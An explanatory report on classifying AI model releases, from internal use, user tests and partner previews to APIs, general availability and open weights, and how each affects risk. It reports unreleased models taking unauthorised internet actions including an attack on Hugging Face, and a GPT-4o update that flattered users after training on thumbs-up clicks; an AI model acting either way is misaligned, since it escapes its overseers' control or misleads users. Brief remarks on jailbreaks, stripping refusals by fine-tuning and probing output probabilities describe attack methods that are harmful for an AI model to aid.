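# How AI model releases are classified, from limited tests to open weights, and what the form of release means for risk

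## What counts as releasing an AI model

Releasing an AI model means making it usable by people outside the organisation that built it. A developer can switch the model on for a small random share of its users, open it to a few chosen companies, put it into a chatbot, let other companies' software call it, or publish the file that contains it. Developers often use several of these forms for the same model, one after another. Researchers have argued over which form suits which model at least since 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-2 in stages. The form matters for risk because it determines what outsiders can do with the model and how much the developer can still do if something goes wrong.

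### Weights and who holds them

Today's leading models are neural networks, programs that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly each point in the network affects the next. During training, the developer's software adjusts the weights repeatedly, using examples, and whatever the model has learned by the end is stored in them. The code that runs the model is short by comparison and much of it is widely known, so anyone who has the weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

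Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but its weights are easy to copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it is harder, since a large model needs more computing power than a home computer has. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, noted that this keeps some people from using a model they are free to download, although they can rent the necessary machines.

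Most people use AI through a hosted release, in which the developer or a partner runs the model in a data centre. Users send it text, for example by typing a question into a chatbot, and get text back. The operator can read the requests, block some of them, quickly replace the model with a corrected version or close the service. Someone who downloads the weights instead can run the model on any suitable machine, and the developer can't see how it is used there. Bengio and colleagues point out that this benefits users, who can keep sensitive data off other companies' servers and adapt the model to a minority language or a medical office. They adapt it by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on their own examples. They can also change the model in ways its developer would never allow.

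No one can recall a model's weights once they are published. Websites that host the file can take it down, which deters casual users, but people who saved a copy can still share it. Sometimes the weights leak before the developer releases them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, Solaiman reports. A leak is a security failure rather than a release in the proper sense, but the developer loses the same control over the model.

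### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Developers build some of their protections into the weights. Usually, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Applied to dangerous requests, this training teaches the model to refuse, for example when asked how to build a bomb. Developers also collect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round these trained refusals, and train the model against them. These protections are useful, but people still get past them. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowd-sourced project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

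Other protections are outside the model, in separate software and in the work of the operator's staff. Filters check each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. The operator also monitors customers' activity for signs of misuse, and staff can close accounts in response. OpenAI reports using protections both inside and outside the model in its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which developers describe their own safety practices. It says it trains the model towards human preferences, then adds monitoring and enforcement at the product level. These product-level protections depend on the developer hosting the model. OpenAI has said it offers its models as services partly because controlling access lets it enforce its policies.

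A developer who releases a model's weights for download can publish a filter alongside them but cannot make anyone run it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a motivated user can remove them by fine-tuning, which Bengio and colleagues judge to be much easier with open weights than with a closed model. Leaving harmful material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because the model never learns the material and there is less for a later user to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times better against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

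### The main forms in brief

An *A/B test* is a trial in which a randomly chosen share of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. The developer then compares how the two groups behave.

A *user-facing product* is an application, such as a chatbot, that lets people use the model without programming. They can use the model only in ways the application supports.

An *API*, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a hosted model. Companies build products on it, so many people who use the model never deal with its developer.

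A model reaches *general availability* when its developer declares it a finished, supported service open to all eligible customers. Earlier access is a preview, whether the developer offers it to everyone or to a chosen group.

In an *open-weight release*, the developer publishes the model's weights for download, with or without the training data and code. Many people call such models "open source", but most do not meet the stricter definition of that term.

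These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of a release. "API" refers to how people access the model, while "general availability" means the developer promises that it is finished and supported. A model can therefore be offered through an API for a year and still be a preview.

### Release and deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, even if all its users work for the developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. OpenAI uses the term the same way in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which sets out different safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Other writers use the word more narrowly, as in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), where deployment means releasing a system.

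Laws also differ on what counts as release. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable ("frontier") models, defines deploying a model narrowly, as making it available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. Separate clauses still require large developers to assess and report the risks of internal use, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains. New York's RAISE Act follows nearly the same pattern. It is still unclear whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European legal texts, passed and proposed, and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public release. Readers therefore learn little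 from a statement that a company has "deployed" a model unless they know who was given access.

Internal use is the closed end of the range, where nobody outside the company can use the model. At the extreme, as Solaiman notes, only a small group within the company knows it exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the length of this stage at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities.

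Delaney and colleagues give several reasons to think that a model can do harm outside the company even when nobody outside uses it. Staff may connect an internal model to the company's code, its security controls and the systems that train the next model, so a mistake or a malicious act can do wider damage than it could through a chat window. Some employees work with versions that lack the usual refusals, and one of them might misuse such a version or steal the weights. Outside testers have also had little or no chance to find the model's faults. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI twice paused training in 2026 after unreleased models under internal test took unauthorised actions on the internet, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot easily judge how common such incidents are because,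 as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues, policymakers and the public can see very little of what happens at this stage.

### One model, six steps

A hypothetical example shows why people can disagree about whether a model has been released. A company called Alder runs a chatbot with 40 million users and has just trained a new model, Wren.

| Month | What Alder does | Who can use Wren | Where the weights are | Can Alder withdraw it? |
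|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Internal trial | 300 employees | Alder's servers | Yes |
| February | Test on 1% of chatbot users | 400,000 people, picked at random | Alder's servers | Yes |
| March | Partner preview; the user test has ended | Staff at 20 chosen firms | Alder's servers | Yes |
| April | Chatbot launch | All 40 million users | Alder's servers | Yes |
| June | API, declared generally available | Any eligible customer, and the users of products built on it | Alder's servers | Yes, though customers' products may break |
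| September | Weights download | Anyone with the hardware | Anywhere | No |

In January Alder has not released Wren, although it could truthfully say that it has deployed it. In February the model counts as released because 400,000 members of the public are using it. But Alder has announced nothing, no one can ask to join, and the press office may well tell a reporter that Wren is not out yet. In March Alder announces the model and it makes headlines, but the number of users falls to a tiny fraction of what it was. If the 20 firms have access mainly to evaluate the model, Alder has not even "deployed" it as SB 53 uses the term.

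Whether Wren counts as released depends on the kind of access a person needs. Ordinary users would say it is out when it launches in April. A software company that wants to build on it has to wait until June and would not call it released before then. A researcher who wants to study the weights has to wait until September and may call Wren a closed model until then.

The table also shows that reach and control change independently. The number of users rises and falls sharply through the spring, while Alder's power to withdraw the model stays the same. Alder loses that power all at once in September, even if only a few thousand people ever download the file. A yes-or-no answer to whether a model has been released cannot describe both reach and control, and neither can a single word like "limited" or "public".

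### Who needs the classification

Developers need a definition of release because their own safety rules refer to it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" model, it also requires safeguards during development, regardless of whether it plans to deploy the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) places a model at the Critical level for the first time, for its ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws, so the second rule now applies in practice.

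The form of release determines what evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, need to test. Chatbot users interact with the model and its filters together, so testing the model alone would misjudge what they can get out of it. For an open-weight release, the filters are irrelevant, and the evaluator has to test what the model can do after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests.

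Regulators have to decide when a developer's legal duties begin. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The report is therefore due before third-party access first counts as deployment. For Wren, a regulator would have to decide whether deployment began with the unannounced user test in February or later.

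A buyer such as a hospital wants to know whether patient records will leave its premises, whether the supplier has promised support or only offered a preview, and who will fix faults. The operator of a hosted model can fix a fault for every customer at once, but a hospital that has downloaded the weights has to install the correction itself, if one is released.

Finally, journalists have to decide whether to say a model has been "released" when only a few people can use it. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and opened it to a small set of cybersecurity partners, with no plan to make it generally available. The headline "Anthropic releases Mythos Preview" would have been accurate, but most of its readers would have thought they could try the model.

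## Identifying limited releases: user tests, anonymous trials and chosen partners

A limited release lets some outsiders use a model before it is available to everyone else. The developer may pick the users at random, enter the model under a made-up name on a website that compares chatbots, or choose the users one by one. These are normally hosted releases, so the developer can monitor how people use the model and switch it off. User tests are much harder for outsiders to spot than partner programmes, because companies announce the programmes in press releases but often run the tests without telling anyone. Participants may find out months later or never.

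### Tests on a share of users

A common way to pick users for an A/B test is to use a formula that assigns each account a number from 0 to 99, spreading accounts evenly across the range, and to give the new model to accounts that get, say, 0. The same account always gets the same number, so nobody switches between versions from day to day. Because users are chosen by chance, the two groups should be alike in age, language and habits, and a clear difference in their behaviour afterwards probably comes from the model.

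OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses such tests for ChatGPT. OpenAI first checks an update with offline evaluations (prepared questions put to the model without any users), safety tests and hands-on trials by staff. If the results are good, a small number of users get the update. OpenAI then looks at combined data from these users, such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two side-by-side answers they prefer, and how they use the chatbot.

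An outsider can rarely prove that a test like this is running, because both groups see the same product name on the same page. If a user is asked to choose between two answers, the company is comparing something, but the user can't tell what. Differences in style between two people's answers to the same question are weaker evidence, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next anyway. Firm evidence nearly always comes from the developer, in release notes or a later explanation.

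The developer sees far more, but only what it has decided to measure. Clicks show whether people liked an answer when they read it, but reveal little about whether the advice was sound. Totals can also hide rare harms. A new model's approval rate still goes up if it pleases a thousand people slightly more but encourages one person in a mental health crisis to stop taking medication.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

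In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, even though it had A/B tested the update first. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional dependence.

OpenAI thinks the fault came from several changes that together weakened the model's main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Reward signals are the ratings that steer a model's training. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

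Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though several worried more about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the good results despite the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

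The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks and then used them to help judge the result, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to do well. A larger test group would only have measured the same thing more precisely.

OpenAI began the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Although OpenAI had full control of the model, it needed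 about five days from the start of the rollout to remove the update, and it could do nothing about the conversations people had already had.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to block launches over bad behaviour even if the A/B results look good. It also plans to run an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases. Outsiders would recognise an alpha phase more easily than an A/B test, because OpenAI would have to invite people to join. But volunteers may differ from ordinary users, so their reactions are a less reliable guide to how others will respond.

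### The reported test of GPT-4 in India

People had unknowingly used unannounced models before. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of a new chatbot in its search engine, Bing, without telling users which model it ran on. The next month, after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on an early version of it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft had tested the chatbot on the public in India in November 2022, under the name "Sidney", but the test attracted hardly any notice. The chatbot had problems then like those that later made headlines, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* adds Indonesia as an apparent second location. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first, or what it had learned from users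 there.

A more serious allegation followed in April 2026, when *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to Madhyamam's summary, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022, against OpenAI's advice and without clearance from the two companies' joint safety board. This may be the same test that came to light in 2023.

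According to a Microsoft document on its AI safety policies, the two companies set thresholds for a model's abilities, and a model that reaches them needs the board's review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft says that GPT-4 went through this process. That would be true even if the first review came after the test, shortly before the public launch in 2023, so the statement does not settle the dispute.

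Whether the test needed approval depends on what "first release" means. If a release begins when outsiders can first use a model, the board should have reviewed GPT-4 before anyone in India tried it. A company that counts only public launches as releases could treat the same test as part of development. Any rule that requires approval before release needs to specify whether a user test counts, because otherwise the people running the test will decide.

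### Anonymous trials on comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, a website created in 2023, lets visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a public ranking that the press and the industry follow closely. Developers can also enter models they have not announced, under names that do not identify the maker. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, had a rule that a model counted as unreleased when "its weights are neither open, nor available via a public API or service" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

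Under this rule, any number of strangers can use a model on the site while it remains officially unreleased. In terms of risk, though, the model has reached the public, even if access is limited. The site picks which two models each visitor gets, so someone seeking dangerous help from a particular model could not count on reaching it.

An unfamiliar name on the site is good evidence that someone is running a trial, but it does not show who. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) matched private models to companies using about 5,800 comparisons collected between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their own identity. Such replies can be wrong, so the matches are not certain. The paper counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the company released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. A separate ranking for models that handle images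 had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. The paper found one variant from the start-up Reka and none from university laboratories.

Developers did not have to publish the scores of these variants. A company could enter many, publish the best result and keep quiet about the rest. This raises the published score even when all the variants are equally good, because every score rests on a limited number of votes and so contains some luck. If a developer enters N variants (at least two) and their measured scores are s₁, s₂, … s_N, then

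E[max(s₁, s₂, … s_N)] > E[sₖ] for every single variant k,

where E means the average over many repetitions. A simple calculation gives a sense of the size. Suppose that the variants are identical and that luck shifts each score by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation), which is close to the precision of the scores in the paper. On average, the best of two will then be about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 15 points, and the best of 27 about 20 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them can raise the score further.

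Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of their own small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each result comes from a single pair and has wide margins of error. The results show that luck and selection can move a model several places, but not how much any particular company gained. The paper's simulations are harder to use because it gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Most of the researchers worked for the AI company Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere had its own models on the ranking, as they disclose.

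Such a trial gives the developer data on what users ask. A developer that runs the model on its own servers receives every question the site sends to that model, but if someone else hosts it, the developer may have to ask for a 20% share. Entering more variants brings in more questions. Cohere received 5.9% of them with one variant and 19.4% with three. These questions are useful for training, so visitors who judge one model may also be helping to train its successor. When the researchers raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

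A developer can withdraw an anonymous model without the public learning whose it was. The site's organisers also retire models quietly, so a model's disappearance does not show that anything went wrong. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had, without notice, almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names.

### Chosen partners and Claude Mythos Preview

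A release to chosen partners is easier to recognise, because the developer usually announces it as a "limited" or "gated" preview. The best evidence is an allow-list, a list of the accounts that may use the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) gives an example. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered Anthropic's model in one region, Northern Virginia, to organisations already on the list, and its staff contacted them directly. It prioritised companies critical to the internet and maintainers of widely used open-source software.

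Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic wanted to give these defenders a head start because the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and attackers with the same model could look for such flaws before anyone had fixed them. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed with the restriction and wrote that Anthropic "didn't release" the model, although more than 50 outside organisations could use it.

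A partner release need not lead to a public one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, then limited Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to small groups of vetted organisations. The Mythos restrictions lasted through several versions, although the word "preview" suggests a public release within a few weeks.

Anthropic could end a partner's access at any time, as with any hosted model, but the partner would still know what the model had already found. A list of previously unknown flaws in a major operating system stays dangerous until someone fixes them, so how well the partners keep secrets matters as much as the number of partners.

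### GPT-5.6 Sol and government approval

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, each of whom the US government had approved by name, according to Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's role more mildly, saying that it had asked for a limited start and that OpenAI had told it who was taking part. OpenAI did not name the partners at the time, so outsiders could not check who had been chosen or why.

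The reasons go back to Anthropic's warning that malicious hackers could use Mythos's skill at finding software flaws. Officials had grown more worried since then, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order letting federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and the government was still working out the process. That month, Anthropic had also taken its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a government directive.

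OpenAI did not think Sol had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI conceded that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model or combining it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for releasing Sol in phases.

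OpenAI still wrote that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks. It accepted the restriction as the best way to a wide release within weeks. The objection has some merit, since a hospital or a water company that was not on the list had to defend itself without the model. But a short delay gives agencies and early partners a chance to find problems before attackers get the same access. How much they can find depends on the time available, and the restricted stage lasted only 13 days. The wider rollout began on Thursday 9 July, the date that Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) had given the day before. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the broad release.

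During those days the partners could reach Sol through OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex, but not through ChatGPT. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that they also had access through Amazon's cloud service. OpenAI's filters checked answers as the model produced them. In higher-risk cases they could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation, and a warning could lead to a review of the whole account. OpenAI wanted to learn whether these checks stopped misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. The approved partners, about 20 in all, could help show whether the checks disrupted legitimate work. They were a poor test of whether the checks stopped misuse, because people approved by the government are unlikely to misuse the model. OpenAI had to rely on hired attackers and automated attacks to test that.

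### Gemini 4 Carbon, first in the ranking

Kavukcuoglu (2026) introduced Google's new model in *Gemini 4 Carbon* on 28 October 2026, calling it the company's strongest. The same day, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) placed it first on the testing firm's index of general ability, with a score of 59. The firm added that Google was giving the model to selected users and that the public could not yet use it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that these first users were people who defend computer systems against attack.

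This was the second such case in a month. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) had ranked Google's previous model level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 30 September. Google's model was also open only to selected users at the time. A score on an outside ranking proves only that the testers had access to the model.

Google widened access to Carbon on 10 November. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, said that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. But Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, explains that consumers needed Google's AI Ultra subscription, which starts at $100 a month in the United States, and that Google gave no date for cheaper plans. Anyone classifying this release has to look up which subscriptions include the model.

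### Trusted access

In some releases, the developer vets people for access to particular capabilities rather than to the whole model. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, verified developers get more useful help with security work from GPT-5.5 than other customers do, while safeguards against misuse stay in place. OpenAI later added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised version in limited preview for people who protect critical infrastructure. Neowin contrasted Trusted Access, which reached thousands of developers, with Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos to a few companies.

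The same model can thus have one form of release for the public and another for vetted users. A check on the user's identity or employer is the sign of trusted access. It also helps to find out what changes once the user passes the check, because sometimes the safeguards do. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the organisations approved for the Sol preview could also get versions with relaxed safeguards. Such a release reaches few people, but each of them can do more harm with it than a member of the public could with the standard version.

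The word "trusted" in a program's name is weak evidence of how carefully its testers were vetted. Google's Gemini App Trusted Tester Program takes applications from enthusiasts who want to try new features early, according to Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?*. Their role is to give feedback, and acceptance does not mean that anyone has judged them safe to use a model with dangerous abilities.

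### Common mistakes

A "limited" release can still reach many people. A test on one per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would have included five million people, far more than any partner programme described here is likely to reach. The number of partners can also be misleading, since one partner may be a company with 100,000 employees. A useful description of a release includes the number of people who can use the model, or a note that the number is unknown.

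A company may also test a model on the public without saying so. Microsoft tested Bing's chatbot on users in India without announcing it, and the test took months to become widely known. Unless a developer has said outright that it ran no user tests, it is accurate to say only that none is known.

A published price also doesn't prove that a model is generally available. Anthropic listed Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), but only participants it had chosen could buy access. Google offered a launch discount on Carbon when only selected users had access. A better check is whether an ordinary new customer can open an account and get an answer from the model.

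The version released to the public may also differ from the one that did well in a trial. Singh and colleagues warn that the version ranked on the Arena is not guaranteed to match the one a company sells through its API. Bing's preview users likewise had an early version of GPT-4. Test results apply to the exact version tested, with the safeguards it had at the time.

A single release date can hide the limited stage. GPT-5.6 Sol went to about 20 partners on 26 June 2026 and began to reach the public on 9 July. News reports called both events a "release". Someone investigating an attack on 1 July would need both dates, because only the approved partners had authorised access that day.

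## Identifying wide hosted releases: products, programming interfaces and general availability

In a wide hosted release, ordinary customers can use the model through a product, an API or both. Anyone can confirm the release by opening an account. It is harder to establish what API customers can do with the model and what the developer means by "experimental", "preview" or "generally available".

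### What an API adds to a product

The company behind a chatbot decides how many messages a subscriber can send, what types of file the chatbot accepts and what standing instructions the model receives. With an API, the customer's own software sends the requests. The customer writes the standing instructions, connects the model to other tools and decides how each answer is used, possibly without anyone reading it.

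Automation greatly increases the number of answers a user can get from a model. A person who asks one question a minute for eight hours gets 480 answers, while a program that sends ten requests a second gets 288,000 in the same time. Developers cap how fast each customer can send requests, but the caps have to be high enough for businesses that serve many people. The volume a hospital group needs to sort its letters would also let a fraudster write a different message to every victim.

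The product's own limits also don't apply through the API. A homework app may tell its model to discuss only school subjects, but a customer who calls the same model through the API does not get that instruction. The developer can still run its filters on API requests, but it knows less about who is using the model, because its contract is with the company that holds the account and not with that company's users.

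Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026, shows a smaller difference. When a filter detects a risky request, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. The API reports the refusal and which filter caused it, and the customer's software can then send the request to another model, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

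Products and APIs are less distinct than they used to be. Some products, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, now carry out long tasks on their own, so calling a release a product does not mean that a person checks each step.

### Grades of API access

"API access" covers several arrangements that differ in what the customer receives and can change.

| What the API offers | What a customer can do with it | What the developer still controls |
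|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Automate work and send requests in bulk | The model, the filters and the account |
| Output probabilities | See how close the model came to answering differently | The same, but each answer reveals more about the model |
| Fine-tuning | Change how a private copy of the model behaves | The weights of the copy, and which training examples to accept |
| Fewer safeguards | Get help that the standard version blocks | Who gets access, and monitoring |

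At each step, a language model calculates how likely every possible next token is, then picks one of the likelier ones. Some APIs return these output probabilities for the leading candidates along with the answer. If a law firm's software asks whether a contract contains a penalty clause, and the model gives "yes" 55% and "no" 44%, the software can send that contract to a lawyer instead of trusting the answer. An attacker can use the same figures to learn which wordings of a request work better, even when the model nearly always refuses. For example, a rewording might raise the chance of a helpful reply from 0.1% to 3%.

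To fine-tune a model through an API, the customer uploads examples, and the developer uses them to train a separate copy of the model on its own machines. A clinic could upload 2,000 of its letters to teach the copy the clinic's style. Harmful examples could weaken the model's trained refusals, as they can when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights. But with an API, the developer can inspect the examples first, test the copy afterwards and delete it if necessary.

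Even basic APIs differ in how much of the model's work they show. Anthropic never returns Fable 5's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers, but customers can ask for a summary. The guide lists five platforms that offer the model, including the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Describing a model as "available by API" is therefore incomplete unless the description specifies the platform, which outputs customers receive, whether they can fine-tune the model and which filters apply to them.

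### What general availability promises

General availability is a commercial promise, usually that the developer will keep the version stable, give notice before shutting it down, and offer support and standard contract terms. Businesses care about this because a model that changes or disappears can break the software they have built on it.

Google made this promise for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June 2025, when Doshi (2025), in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, told developers they could now "build production applications with confidence", meaning software that real customers depend on. The previews had come with no such assurance. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, reminded developers the same day that Google would switch off the 6 May preview on 19 June. Prices could also change when a preview became stable. Google says it tries to keep them the same, but it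 doubled the input price of a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from $0.15 to $0.30 per million tokens.

The general availability label doesn't indicate how safe a model is. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick write that the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro had "no changes from the 06-05 preview", so its risks were the same on 17 June, when it received the label, as the day before. Doshi mentions that companies including Snap had by then been using the latest versions in production for weeks. A developer may require a model to pass certain tests before general availability, but then the requirement and the test results are the evidence of safety.

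A generally available model is not necessarily included in every subscription. Anthropic declared Fable 5 generally available on its first day, but the company planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge for it separately, because the company could not predict demand.

Developers' documentation is the best place to check a model's status. It normally lists the exact name that software uses to request each version. Google's stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is "gemini-2.5-pro", while its preview names include a date. A customer whose software still requests a dated preview is not using the stable version, even if the press has reported that the model is generally available.

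### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from experimental to stable

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public 12 weeks before declaring it generally available. Critics objected that Google published no safety report with that first release. Such a report, often called a model card or system card, describes how the developer tested a model and what risks and limitations it found.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a page by PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to slow AI development, gives most of the dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. On 25 March 2025 Google opened "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" to anyone for free. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said there was no model card because the company considered the release experimental. On 16 April Google launched "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", which PauseAI describes as essentially the same model, and published a card. On 28 April Google added a mention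 of outside testers to the card without naming them. It released the stable version on 17 June, after more previews in May and June.

Google said it had tested the model before release and would publish the results later. According to Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, a spokesperson first told Fortune on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming". The model card of 16 April was also meant to be provisional. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) says that Google publishes one detailed technical report per model family, and that the next would come after the 2.5 series became generally available. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, confirms that Google wrote technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

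This makes some sense, because Google replaced the May preview within about six weeks, and a long report on it would soon have described a model that nobody could use. But CCStartup's *Google Gemini's frenzied AI releases seem to sideline AI safety reports* (2025) notes that Google was also reportedly late with reports on older models, not just experimental ones.

### The charge of broken promises

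Nolan and Kahn describe several voluntary promises Google had made about reporting. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases of models more powerful than the best then available. The reports would cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code that asks developers to report their systems' capabilities and limitations publicly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about risk assessments and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in them.

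Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and noted that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or plane to market and investigate its safety afterwards. When the six-page card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called its information on safety evaluations "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

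Whether Google broke a promise depends on which one is meant. The Seoul text requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it, and Google said it had done that. Publishing the results three weeks late does not contradict that wording, so PauseAI claims only that Google violated its "spirit". The White House promise supports the critics' case better because it is about publishing reports and applies to public releases, but as Nolan and Kahn describe it, it sets no deadline.

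The critics' strongest complaint is about outside testing. Google had promised to explain the role of governments, but it did not answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model. The model's first card did not mention outside testing.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers took up the complaint in an open letter published by PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that they asked Google to set a timetable for safety reports on all future releases, name the outside testers and the dates of their tests, and define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5. The reply came five months after the model's release and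 answered part of the question Fortune had asked in April.

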